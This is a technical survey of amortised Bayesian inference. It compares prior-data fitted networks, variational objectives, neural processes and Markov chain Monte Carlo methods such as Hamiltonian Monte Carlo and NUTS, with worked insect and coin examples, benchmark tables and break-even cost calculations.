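| Method | Mixture (squared error) | Regression, 1 input (squared error) | Regression, 25 inputs (squared error) | Classification, 2 inputs (accuracy) |
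|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the prior | 5.00 | 65.9 | 832 | 50.3% |
| Normal, forward | 2.50 | 49.7 | 681 | 59.6% |
| Normal, reverse | 0.49 | 0.42 | 102 | 92.6% |
| Flow, forward | 0.62 | 16.1 | 539 | 77.3% |
| Flow, reverse | 0.47 | 0.39 | 103 | 93.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.48 | 0.37 | 98 | 91.8% |

The reverse objective performed much better on models with many equivalent peaks, where the forward objective spread a normal distribution over all the peaks and produced parameters that did not fit the data. On simpler problems the objectives barely differed. For example, when estimating the mean of a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, the networks with a normal output had squared errors of 102.8 and 102.5. The flow helped the forward objective a great deal but the reverse one very little. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to the reverse divergence tending to settle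 on a single peak even when the family could represent several.

A comparison with samples from Langevin dynamics, another Markov chain method, gave a different ranking. For the mixture, the flow's squared Wasserstein distance from those samples (the average squared distance needed to move one set of samples onto the other) was 1.20 with the forward objective and 3.00 with the reverse. So the forward objective captured the posterior better, even though its predictions were worse. For regression with 25 inputs, every network was almost as far from the Langevin samples as the prior was, at about 36 in each case, so neither objective recovered that posterior, though the Langevin chains may not have recovered it either.

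Mittal and colleagues conclude that the reverse objective is better for prediction, but their measure of prediction favours it. They drew individual parameter values from q, made a single best guess with each, and averaged the errors. This measures how well typical draws predict, not the quality of the averaged predictive distribution. In the first example with two peaks, the expected squared error of such a guess is 35 for the exact posterior, the normal on one peak and the wide normal, although their log losses differ by up to 7.3 nats. The measure can also penalise justified uncertainty. On the mixture, a single set of parameters fitted by maximum likelihood had an error of 0.42, lower than the 0.48 of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The forward objective's errors on neural networks are too large for the choice of measure to explain, but they concern posteriors over parameters. A prior-data fitted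 network also uses the forward divergence, but it avoids the problem by predicting observations directly.

The reverse objective has another advantage when the assumed model is wrong. In one test, the data came from a Gaussian process, but the networks inferred the weights of a small neural network. With a normal distribution as the output, the squared error was 14.7 for the forward objective and 0.155 for the reverse. Training with the reverse objective directly on Gaussian process data reduced the error to 0.066. The forward objective cannot use such data because they come without matching parameter values.

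### Lower bounds for held-out data

An ELBO can also bound a quantity other than the evidence of a whole data set. Latent neural processes, the version with a random hidden variable z, split each data set into a context D and held-out values x. A bound on log p(x | D) needs the model's posterior p(z | D) in the role of the prior, but nobody can compute it. Garnelo and colleagues replaced it with the encoder's own output, so that training maximises

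L = E_{q(z|D,x)}[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | D, x) || q(z | D))

The same encoder produces both distributions, once with the held-out values and once without.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes*, point out that L is no longer a valid ELBO for the original model. It is valid if each context has its own model with prior q(z | D), but these priors are not guaranteed to be consistent with a single Bayesian model. *Amortized Variational Inference of Latent Intensities from Replicated Point Patterns* (2026) explicitly adopts this per-context interpretation. It distinguishes the ELBO under a fixed normal prior from the ELBO under a learned conditional prior, and trains on the second.

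Foong and colleagues also show what L leaves out. If log q(x | D) is the log probability that the network's own forecast gives to the held-out values, then

log q(x | D) = L + KL(q(z | D, x) || r(z))

where r is the result of updating q(z | D) on x by Bayes' rule. Maximising L therefore raises a lower bound on the objective that a prior-data fitted network maximises directly. The extra term penalises an encoder whose output after seeing x disagrees with Bayes' rule, which uses up some of the network's capacity on something other than the forecast.

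Foong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the bound when only predictions matter. They estimate log q(x | D) directly by drawing 16 to 32 values of z and taking the logarithm of the average likelihood. They trained an attentive neural process, whose encoder uses attention, with each objective on three kinds of artificial function. On functions from a Gaussian process with a Matérn-5/2 kernel, the average log likelihood was −0.73 with the direct estimate and −0.96 with L. The direct estimate did better in five of six comparisons, including all three outside the range of training inputs. L did better on sawtooth waves within that range, with 0.20 against 0.09. The reported values are themselves lower bounds, so small differences mean little. A conditional neural process has no random z, so it needs no bound. *Sparse Gaussian Neural Processes* (2025) describes training it by maximising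 the predictive likelihood.

The log probability of a whole data set is log p(D) + log p(x | D), where D is the context and x is the held-out values. Neural processes fit only the second term, so they don't model the context. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) argues that this can make the problem easier. Its example is a prior that allows just two functions. A model of the prior has to represent both, but once the context shows which function is present, the posterior has only one peak.

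Gordon and colleagues compared their predictive objective with the ELBO on image classification. Their network outputs a normal distribution over the weights of a classifier. In the variational versions, the objective was the ELBO of all the task's labelled images, with no held-out split. The amortised version used the same network, and the other optimised a separate distribution for every task. On handwritten characters from five classes, the log losses were:

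| Labelled images per class | ELBO, amortised | ELBO, separate for each task | Predictive objective, amortised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.144 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

With one image per class, removing amortisation reduced the deficit only slightly, so most of it came from the objective. With five images per class, removing amortisation eliminated most of the deficit. Gordon and colleagues attribute the deficit to variational inference's tendency to underfit small data sets, which inference networks make worse. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the divergence from that of the held-out split, because both changed together.

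The predictive objective has a weakness of its own when training uses few samples. With a single draw θ from q, the average loss for an insect of length x is, apart from a constant,

[(x − m)² + s²] / 8

which is lowest at s² = 0. The network would learn to report the species mean with complete certainty, and its forecast after three lengths would have a variance of 4 instead of 5.16. More draws weaken this effect, because the logarithm then applies to an average over several values of θ.

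*Meta-Learning with Shared Amortized Variational Inference* (Iakovleva, Verbeek and Alahari, 2020) reports this collapse in a repeat of an experiment by Gordon and colleagues. Each task is an unknown mean with five observations, so the exact posterior is known. Training with few samples severely underestimated the posterior variance, whereas training with an ELBO for the held-out observations recovered it well even with one sample. Like a latent neural process, the paper's method uses the same network for both distributions in the bound. The KL term would become infinite if the distribution given the context alone collapsed to a point while the other did not.

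On photographs from five classes, this change of objective raised the accuracy of Gordon and colleagues' classifier from 68.0% to 69.8% with five labelled images per class, but made no difference with one (52.5% against 52.4%). Two separate networks did worse than the shared one in both cases. In the image experiments, the KL term also had an adjustable weight, so the objective was not strictly an ELBO. Foong and colleagues recommend the predictive objective because it suits the goal better, whereas Iakovleva and colleagues recommend the bound because it is easier to estimate from a few samples.

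### Amortised Bayesian neural networks

The unknowns can also be all the weights of a neural network. In *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning*, Ashman, Rochussen and Weller (2023) train an inference network that turns each data point into an approximate likelihood for the weights of each layer. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior gives a distribution over that layer's weights that depends on the weights of earlier layers. Training maximises the ordinary ELBO averaged over data sets, and inference on a new data set then needs only one pass.

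Ashman and colleagues drew data sets of 10 to 20 training points from a Gaussian process and trained their method on either one data set or 100. Their plots show sensible predictions for a new data set in both cases, whereas a convolutional conditional neural process did poorly after training on only one. A plausible reason is that the method has Bayes' rule and a fixed prior built in, so it has less to learn across tasks. They call the results very preliminary and report no numerical scores.

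Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, extend this design and also learn the prior over the weights W. Their objective adds the log probability of held-out values to the ELBO of the context. They prove that with unlimited data sets, maximising it minimises the sum of three average divergences:

- the forward divergence from the exact prediction to the network's prediction
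- the forward divergence from the true distribution of the context's output values to the one implied by the learned prior
- the reverse divergence from the approximate posterior q(W | D) to the model's posterior

The ELBO alone accounts for the last two. In their experiments, training on the ELBO alone often stayed stuck near the initial prior's behaviour, and training on held-out predictions alone gave poor models or became numerically unstable. They suspect that the two objectives have the same best solutions but different inferior ones, which would make their sum easier to optimise.

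| Method | Amortised | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Standard variational inference | no | ELBO |
| Expectation propagation | no | forward divergence, one factor at a time |
| Variational autoencoder | yes | ELBO |
| Latent neural process | yes | ELBO for held-out values, with a learned prior |
| Gordon and colleagues | yes | predictive log loss |
| Iakovleva and colleagues | yes | ELBO for held-out values, with a learned prior |
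| Ashman and colleagues | yes | ELBO |
| Rochussen and Fortuin | yes | predictive log loss and ELBO |
| Prior-data fitted network | yes | predictive log loss |

To test the approximate posterior, Rochussen and Fortuin generated data from a neural network with known prior and noise, so that they could estimate the log evidence by sampling and use it to calculate the reverse divergence. Their amortised method came close to the true posterior. Simpler variational methods, which optimised a normal distribution over the weights for the given data set, did much worse, especially when they assumed little noise. As a result, the ELBOs of the simpler methods were highest at a noise level above the true one, which illustrates why it is risky to choose a model by its ELBO.

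Keeping the prior separate from the inference network is useful when there are few data sets to learn from, because a user can then restrict the prior's flexibility. In one experiment, Rochussen and Fortuin trained on measurements of male and female abalone, a shellfish, and predicted the ages of immature ones. The method did best when training adjusted 80% of the prior's parameters and left the rest at standard values. With ten data sets of gene activity, adjusting 50% worked best. A network that outputs only predictions has no separate prior to restrict in this way.

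## Markov chain Monte Carlo, and accuracy and cost measured side by side

Variational inference can get no closer to the posterior than the best member of its chosen family, however long the optimiser runs. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is not limited to such a family. It generates a long series of values of θ, called draws, that visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and the draws serve as the approximation. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, describe MCMC as sometimes less efficient than deterministic approximations, but more widely applicable and unbiased in the limit of a long run.

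### A Metropolis step

The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953. Take the insect posterior under the exponential prior, which is practically a normal distribution with centre 14.2 cm and standard deviation 1.155 cm, and suppose the chain is at 14 cm. The algorithm proposes a random nearby value, say 15 cm, and computes the ratio of the two posterior densities:

p(15 | D) / p(14 | D) = exp(−(0.8² − 0.2²) / (2 × 4/3)) = 0.80

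The chain moves from 14 to 15 with probability 0.80. Otherwise it stays at 14, which counts as another draw. The ratio for a move from 15 to 14 is above one, so the algorithm always accepts it. The evidence p(D) cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm needs only the prior times the likelihood.

This rule works because it balances the moves between any two values. The density at 14 is 1.25 times the density at 15, and 1.25 × 0.80 = 1, so a chain that already follows the posterior moves from 14 to 15 as often as from 15 to 14. The chain therefore continues to follow the posterior at every later step. If the chain can reach every region, its distribution approaches the posterior from any starting point. The earliest draws still depend on the starting point, so users discard them as warm-up.

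### Moves that follow the gradient

With many unknowns, a Metropolis chain is slow. Most large proposals land where the posterior density is low, and small ones make little progress. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* chooses better proposals by using g(θ), the gradient of the log posterior. It treats θ as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random momentum r, and follows its motion in steps of size ε:

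r ← r + (ε/2) g(θ)

θ ← θ + ε r

r ← r + (ε/2) g(θ)

The gradient pulls the particle towards high density. At the end of the path, the algorithm applies the Metropolis rule to the posterior density multiplied by the density of the momentum. If the simulation of the motion were exact, this product would stay constant and the algorithm would accept every proposal. For the insects, the gradient is g(θ) = (14.2 − θ) / (4/3). With a starting momentum of 1 and a step size of 0.5, four steps propose a move from 14 to 15.4 cm, which the algorithm accepts with probability 0.98. Plain Metropolis would accept the same move with probability 0.59.

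Hoffman and Gelman estimate that the computation needed for one independent draw grows roughly as D² for Metropolis and D^(5/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where D is the number of unknowns. Going from 10 unknowns to 1,000 therefore multiplies the computation by about 10,000 for Metropolis and 316 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

The number of steps per path is hard to choose. Too few steps bring back the random walk, and too many make the particle turn round and retrace its path. The *No-U-Turn Sampler*, or NUTS, sets the number automatically. It extends the path by 1, then 2, then 4 steps, and so on, each time choosing at random whether to go forwards or backwards. When part of the path starts to double back, it stops and picks one of the visited points under rules that preserve the balance between moves in opposite directions. In the insect example, the particle starts to return after the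 fourth step, when its momentum has just become negative, but stopping there without these rules would upset that balance. *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025) notes that the statistical software Stan is built on a version of NUTS, and that this has arguably made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the default for general-purpose Bayesian computation.

### From draws to a forecast

To predict the next observation, the program averages the forecasts that the S draws imply:

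p(x | D) ≈ (1/S) [p(x | θ₁) + … + p(x | θ_S)]

For the insects, each draw gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The average of many such curves approaches the exact forecast, whose standard deviation is 2.31 cm.

The average of S independent draws has 1/S the variance of a single draw, so its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√S. The error in the estimated species mean is about 0.12 cm with 100 independent draws and 0.012 cm with 10,000. The forecast's extra log loss shrinks faster, because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small error. In this example, the extra loss is about 0.17/S nats, which is below 0.002 nats with 100 independent draws.

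Successive draws from a chain are correlated, so each adds less information than an independent draw. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would give the same error. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and decays geometrically with distance, 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 530.

MCMC does all its computation on the user's own data set, with no outer loop, and running it longer brings the answer closer to the exact one. A trained network with fixed weights always returns the same forecast for a given data set, so running it longer doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

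The guarantee applies only as the number of steps goes to infinity. In the earlier example of a posterior with peaks at −4 and 4, the density halfway between them is about 1/1,500 of the density at a peak. A chain with short steps can stay near one peak for a very long time, and its forecast then has 7.3 nats of extra log loss, the same as the variational approximation that covers one peak. Users therefore run several chains from different starting points and compare them. A common check, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, even if they have all missed the same peak.

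### The first measurements

In 2021, Müller and colleagues compared prior-data fitted networks with variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo. They started with Gaussian processes whose hyperparameters, such as the smoothness of the functions, were known, so that they could compute the exact prediction. On data sets with five input variables and up to 2,000 observations, the networks came very close to the lowest possible loss, and training on more simulated data sets brought them closer.

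When the hyperparameters are unknown, the exact prediction can't be computed. One common approximation finds their most probable setting and treats it as known. Another samples settings with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The network had a lower average loss than both.

The last test used small Bayesian neural networks, whose unknowns are the weights. Each of the 100 test data sets had 100 observations as context and 200 to predict. The variational baseline was stochastic variational inference, which maximises the ELBO using random gradient estimates.

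| Prior | Method compared | Speed advantage of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, unknown hyperparameters | fitted hyperparameters | over 200 times |
| Gaussian process, unknown hyperparameters | NUTS | 1,000 to 8,000 times |
| Bayesian neural network | stochastic variational inference | 1,000 times |
| Bayesian neural network | NUTS | 10,000 times |

The figures for Bayesian neural networks compare the times to reach the same loss, and none of the figures includes training time. NUTS ran on a CPU, where it was faster than on a GPU. For the Bayesian neural networks, the meta-learned network and the variational method ran on a GPU, and NUTS had only one chain, which is a small number for a posterior with many peaks.

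Aitchison's theorem implies that a sampler that scores worse than the network has not reached the exact prediction. The experiments show that the network beat samplers with those budgets, but they can't show how far the network was from the exact answer. Hülskamp and colleagues make this criticism of the sampling reference, and add that the released code covers only some of the experiments and appears to contain inconsistencies.

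Müller and colleagues also compared classifiers on small real tables, with 30 labelled rows as context. Their prior-data fitted networks took 13 seconds on a graphics processor for the whole benchmark. Bayesian neural networks fitted by stochastic variational inference took just over 12 hours, including the hyperparameter search, and had an average calibration error of 0.089, compared with 0.025 for the prior-data fitted networks. The prior-data fitted networks had a richer prior, which also covered the architecture of the Bayesian neural network, so the difference in accuracy does not come only from the inference method.

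### A comparison with 24 chains

Hülskamp and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a much stronger sampler. Their tasks were yes-or-no classification problems with four input variables, and a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers generated the labels. The inputs were either normally distributed or came from the simulator used to train TabICL, which produces correlated columns, categorical variables and irregular distributions. The researchers trained new networks on each type of input.

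The reference combined 24 chains for each of 512 tasks per layer width. Each chain ran for 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and the researchers kept every tenth draw. This adds up to 1.44 million steps per task, whereas a trained network needs one forward pass. Using more than about twelve chains improved the reference only slightly.

This time MCMC had the lower loss, but only slightly. To judge the size of the difference, Hülskamp and colleagues divided the network's KL divergence from the 24 combined chains by a single chain's divergence from the same combination. The table gives this ratio for their large network and normally distributed inputs.

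| Table sizes in training | 64 observations | 4,096 observations |
|---|---|---|
| evenly spread | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| evenly spread on a logarithmic scale | 3.0 | 11 |

A single chain was therefore closer to the reference than the network was, although each chain has a slight advantage because it is part of the reference. The ratio can rise because the network gets worse or because the chains agree more closely, so it does not show how the absolute error changes with context size.

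The table sizes used in training affect the gap. Training tables had between 16 and 4,608 rows, of which 10 to 90% formed the context. When sizes were spread evenly over this range, half of the tables had more than about 2,300 rows and 2% had fewer than 128, compared with 12% and 37% when sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The network trained with the logarithmic spread was therefore trained on few large contexts, which is consistent with its ratio of 11. But it also had the higher ratio at 64 observations, a context size that was more common in its training, so a lack of training examples cannot be the whole explanation.

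A few inputs accounted for most of the divergence. For the network trained on evenly spread table sizes, the worst 10% of inputs contributed 60 to 66% of the total at 64 observations and more than 80% at 1,024 or more. At 4,096 observations, this network's probability lay outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs, compared with two thirds for the network trained mostly on small tables.

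An ordinary calibration check would have missed these errors. It tests whether, for example, events with a forecast probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Both the network and the reference did well on this kind of check at 64 or more observations. A network can do well even if it is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, because these errors can cancel in the average.

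The same comparison for regression shows that the sampler's results also need checking. With moderate amounts of data, almost all of the network's deficit relative to the MCMC reference came from low-noise tasks, where the posterior narrows quickly. The network's forecasts there were less accurate and wider. With the largest contexts, the network predicted better than the reference on these tasks, because the chains had settled on solutions of unequal quality and averaging them with equal weight made the combined forecast too wide.

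Some networks output a posterior over the unknowns instead of a prediction, and there is some evidence that these posteriors are accurate. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and others, who compared transformers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational methods on regression and mixture models. The transformers often came close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and on some measures did better than the classical approximations.

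### Forecasting learning curves

A practical application is forecasting how a machine-learning model will improve with further training. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) used a network to extend a learning curve, the record of a model's accuracy after each round of training. Their prior combines three simple growth curves with random weights and adds noise. They trained the network on up to 10 million simulated curves, and its forecasts are probability distributions over 1,000 bins.

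They compared it with an MCMC method under the same prior, trying many settings of each. Both ran on the same type of processor. The table gives the average log likelihood (higher is better) of the rest of the curve for 10,000 new simulated curves.

| Method | 10% of curve seen | 40% seen | 80% seen | Seconds per curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MCMC setting | 1.64 | 2.29 | 2.49 | 103 |
| Smallest network | 1.58 | 2.28 | 2.43 | 0.004 |
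| Medium network | 1.65 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 0.006 |
| Largest network | 1.76 | 2.40 | 2.52 | 0.050 |

The medium network was at least as accurate as MCMC and more than 15,000 times faster. Keeping only every hundredth draw cut the sampler's time to 45 seconds with little loss of quality. With 10% of the curve visible, the largest network scored 0.12 nats better than the sampler. By Aitchison's theorem, the exact prediction would score at least as well as that network, so the sampler's forecasts were at least 0.12 nats worse than exact, apart from chance variation in the test curves. Longer chains still improved the sampler's results. It also used no gradients, and a gradient-based sampler such as NUTS might have done better.

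On 20,000 real learning curves from four collections, the network ranked above MCMC with the same prior on three collections and about level with it on the fourth. On one of the three, MCMC with an older, broader prior did best when only a small part of each curve was visible. The choice of prior mattered more there than the method of inference.

Adriaensen and colleagues used the forecasts to stop unpromising training runs early. On 45 of 53 problems, this found good models two to six times faster than training every model to the end. The forecasts for one search, made after every round of training, took up to a minute in total. At 0.05 seconds each, that is about 1,200 forecasts, which would take the best MCMC setting roughly 34 hours. Early stopping failed on the three problems from the collection where the older prior had done well. The curves in those three problems had a shape that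 did not occur in the network's prior.

### The break-even point

These speed comparisons leave out the cost of training, which a user has to recover through repeated use. If training takes T seconds, and one data set takes c seconds with a sampler and a much shorter time t with the network, the network has saved time overall after

T / (c − t)

data sets. Müller and colleagues trained a classifier for small tables, with a Gaussian process prior, in 2 hours and 44 minutes, or 9,840 seconds. If each use saves 60 seconds of sampling, an illustrative figure, the break-even point is 9,840 / 60 = 164 data sets. If each use saves only one second, it is 9,840.

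Published timings allow the same calculation for real cases. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) infers the parameters of simulated networks of nodes and links. Training the neural network took 39 minutes, and it then handled 500 data sets in 0.92 seconds. MCMC took 33 minutes for the same 500. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) reports times for four statistical models, using a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that runs thousands of chains in parallel.

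| Problem | Source | Training time | Sampling time per data set | Break-even point (data sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with yes-or-no outcomes | Li and colleagues | 0.8 min | 4 s | about 12 |
| Perception in mice | Li and colleagues | 6 min | 16 s | about 23 |
| Distribution of extreme values | Li and colleagues | 3 min | 5 s | about 35 |
| Human decision times | Li and colleagues | 85 min | 46 s | about 110 |
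| Learning curves | Adriaensen and colleagues | 8 h | 103 s | about 280 |
| Networks of nodes and links | *From Mice to Trains* | 39 min | 4 s | about 590 |

The break-even point can also come almost immediately. *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) uses a network to infer the properties of atmospheres from observations. Training the network takes about as much computation as one run of the usual sampling method. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) mentions break-even points ranging from five data sets or fewer to dozens, and recommends measuring them by effective sample size per unit of time, which accounts for the quality of the draws.

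The figures in the table do not account for quality or for the time people spend designing and tuning a network. The hardware also differs. Adriaensen and colleagues trained their network on a GPU but timed both methods on a CPU.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that one network can be used for every data set. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) points out that a trained network is specific to its model and to features of its training data, such as the number of parameters and the size of the data sets. Studies of human decisions vary in their number of experimental conditions, and training a separate network for each design can take more computation than it saves. Changing the prior also requires a new network. In the example with a break-even point of 164 data sets, a user who revises the prior three times has to train four networks, which raises the break-even point to 656.

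### The case for networks in prediction

In a 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues predict that prior-data fitted networks will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. They argue that a forward pass is simple to run, whereas MCMC and variational methods are easy to implement incorrectly. A network can also handle almost any kind of unknown because it never represents the unknowns. For example, a simulator can draw the architecture of a Bayesian neural network and then its weights, but a sampler would need special techniques to jump between architectures with different numbers of weights. Müller and colleagues also expect computing power for training neural networks to grow faster than computing power for specialised inference, which would favour methods that do most of their computation in training.

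The argument about complex unknowns is the strongest of these. The simulators used to train current networks for tables draw a random graph, assign functions to its nodes and read off a few nodes as the columns. Hülskamp and colleagues explain why MCMC cannot practically sample the posterior under such a prior. Most nodes are hidden, so the likelihood has no formula. Converting a node to categories makes the likelihood discontinuous, so gradient-based samplers lack useful gradients. Some steps depend on the whole table, so the rows are not independent given the model. The number of unknowns also changes with the graph, which has 2 to 32 nodes in TabICLv2. Direct comparisons with MCMC are therefore limited to simpler priors, and researchers have to judge the accuracy of the most widely used kind of network by other means.

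The position paper also lists weaknesses. The networks hide the unknowns from the user, work best on small data sets, and can be slow when a user needs quick predictions for many new points. It is often unclear which data sets they handle well. Training can also take a lot of computing time. The second version of TabPFN took 2,700 hours to train on graphics processors. If each use saves 60 seconds, it would have to be used on 162,000 data sets to make up that time.

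The coin example from earlier exposes a weakness in the original network, which reads the tosses as an unordered set and combines them by weighted averages. If every toss is heads, the average is the same after four tosses as after forty, so the network gives the same prediction in both cases. The exact probability of another head is 5/6 after four tosses and 41/42 after forty. The second version of TabPFN avoids the problem by adding random noise to the inputs, so that no two rows are identical. Müller and colleagues consider this a workaround and would prefer a change to the architecture.

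A network would not need retraining for every new prior if the prior were part of its input. A network for the insects could take the standard deviation within species as an extra number, which the biologist could then change from 2 to 3 cm without retraining. Existing networks already accept some information about the prior, such as a user's belief about where an unknown function has its maximum. Müller and colleagues propose a much more general network, trained on a large number of random programs, that reads a short program describing the prior. Such a network would remove one of the main advantages of sampling. But it would have to learn a much larger set of tasks, and its error would probably be greatest for unusual programs, just as the error of current networks is greatest for unusual contexts.

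### The case for sampling

In their position paper, Müller and colleagues acknowledge the objection that MCMC is correct given unlimited computing and provides a posterior for the model's unknown quantities. They accept that MCMC and variational inference still dominate Bayesian inference in general, and limit their forecast to prediction. A scientist who wants to know a species' mean length, or the size of a drug's effect, needs a posterior for that quantity. A network can learn to output that posterior, but only for quantities chosen before training.

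Sampling is also the natural choice for a single analysis. If a model takes a few minutes to sample, an analyst with one data set gains nothing by training a network for hours. Statisticians usually revise a model several times after seeing how well it fits, and a sampler can run on each new version immediately.

MCMC also has better checks for individual data sets. An analyst can compare chains, run them longer and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues describe the standard check for an amortised posterior, *simulation-based calibration*, which finds the rank of the true parameter among draws from the network's posterior for each simulated data set. If the posteriors are correct, every rank is equally likely.

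This check averages over many data sets, so it gives little information about the user's own data set. It can also miss serious failures. For example, a network that ignored the insects' lengths and always returned the prior, with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 3 cm, would pass, because the true species means follow that distribution. Li and colleagues therefore also compare the network's estimates with the true parameters, which would expose this failure.

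### Starting or correcting a sampler with a network

Li and colleagues combine the two approaches for problems with thousands of data sets. Their network outputs a posterior over the unknowns. The procedure has three steps, and each data set goes through only as many as it needs.

1. The network produces 2,000 draws. A test compares summary statistics of the data set with those of the training data, and the procedure accepts the draws unless the data set lies further from the training average than 95% of the training data sets.
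2. For rejected data sets, *importance sampling* corrects the draws. Each draw receives a weight equal to prior times likelihood, divided by the density the network gave it. The procedure accepts the result if the largest weights are not too extreme.
3. For the remaining data sets, 2,048 short chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo start from the network's draws.

In the insect example, the encoder that ignores the normal prior gives a posterior centred on 14.33 cm and proportional to the likelihood. Each draw's weight is the prior times the likelihood, divided by this density. The likelihood cancels, so the weights are proportional to the prior, and a draw at 13 cm gets 2.4 times the weight of a draw at 15 cm. Apart from sampling error, the mean of the weighted draws is 13.77 cm, the exact posterior mean.

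Weights can't restore regions that have no draws. If a network covers only one of two peaks, so will the weighted draws, and the weights might still look even. Li and colleagues therefore prefer the forward divergence for training, because it tends to produce posteriors that are too wide rather than too narrow.

| Problem | Data sets | Accepted in step 1 | Accepted in step 2 | Accepted in step 3 | Total time | Estimated time with sampling only |
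|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decision times | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

The whole procedure took about half a day instead of ten days. Many of the extreme-value data sets failed the first test because Li and colleagues deliberately generated them from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. For human decision times, the last step handled fewer than 5% of the data sets but took 80% of the time.

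When checked against long NUTS runs, the draws accepted in the first step were less accurate than those from the later steps, but still good for most data sets. The first test measures only how unusual a data set is, so it cannot detect inaccurate draws for an ordinary data set. A user who needs more certainty can send every data set through the second step, which took 0.06 to 3 seconds per accepted data set.

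Rejected draws can still be useful as starting points. On 20 difficult data sets per problem, they shortened the warm-up compared with random starting points in the extreme-value and decision-time problems. They made little difference in the yes-or-no regression problem, and random starting points were at first faster in the mouse perception problem.

The procedure requires a likelihood that the program can evaluate, and Li and colleagues expect difficulties with more than about ten unknowns. It also requires draws of the unknowns, so it cannot correct a prior-data fitted network that outputs only a forecast. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* mentions another combination, in which a network approximates the likelihood and MCMC uses that approximation to sample the unknowns. Each data set still needs its own MCMC run, but the user can change the prior without retraining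 the network, as long as the new prior stays within the range of parameters that the network has learned.

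## What the network computes instead of a posterior

Unlike a sampler or a variational method, a prior-data fitted network doesn't give the user a posterior over the unknown quantities θ. But its forecasts have to reflect what the context implies about θ, so the network's internal values must contain at least part of the information in the posterior. Researchers have searched for this information inside trained networks, and have designed networks by hand to show how attention layers could calculate the forecast.

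### Sufficient statistics

A *statistic* is any summary of the data. It is *sufficient* for θ if, given its value, the distribution of the data does not depend on θ. If a coin lands heads in three of four tosses, the single tail could have come first, second, third or last, and each of these orders has probability 1/4 whatever the coin's bias. The order therefore contains no information about the bias, so the counts of heads and tails are sufficient.

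With the counts, Bayes' rule becomes addition. Under the uniform prior, a and b both start at 1, and each head adds one to a while each tail adds one to b. The posterior density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), and a/(a + b) gives the forecast of 2/3 found earlier. For the insects with a known spread within species, the number of specimens and the sum of their lengths are sufficient statistics.

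A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it keeps no unnecessary detail. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that several fields independently arrived at the idea of a minimal summary of the past for predicting the future.

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) explain why training on prediction should produce such summaries. If a network forecasts perfectly, and its forecast depends on the data only through one internal vector, that vector must contain everything in the data that matters for the forecast. They prove that when the order of the data is irrelevant, as with coin tosses, the vector is also a sufficient statistic, so it determines the posterior.

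The vector does not have to contain the number of observations, though. The exact forecast is 1/2 both before the first toss and after 50 heads in 100 tosses, but the two posteriors are very different. One more head would raise the forecast to 0.667 in the first case and to 0.505 in the second. A recurrent network reads each toss only once, so it has to keep information in memory that distinguishes the two cases. A transformer can reread the whole context for its next forecast, so its last layer needs only the current forecast, 1/2.

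### Recurrent networks and exact Bayesian agents

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether trained recurrent networks keep such a summary, using ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with known exact solutions. The prediction tasks covered coin tosses, draws from three categories, and exponential and normal data, each under two or three priors. In the bandit tasks, an agent chose between two options 20 times. The networks had a layer of LSTM memory between two ordinary layers. In the prediction tasks, this memory held 64 numbers, although an exact agent needs at most three.

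After training, the networks' forecasts were almost exact. For a coin with a uniform prior, the KL divergences from the exact forecasts totaled 0.006 nats over 20 tosses, compared with 2.7 nats for always forecasting 1/2. In the bandit tasks, the networks' reward differed from the exact agent's by between 0.08 and 0.42 before training and by 0.01 or less afterward.

The researchers compared the internal calculations of the network and the exact agent by treating both as *state machines*. A state machine has a memory state, a rule for updating it after each observation, and a rule for turning it into an output. One machine *simulates* another if we can match every state of the second to a state of the first, so that matched states give the same output and remain matched after both machines receive the same observation.

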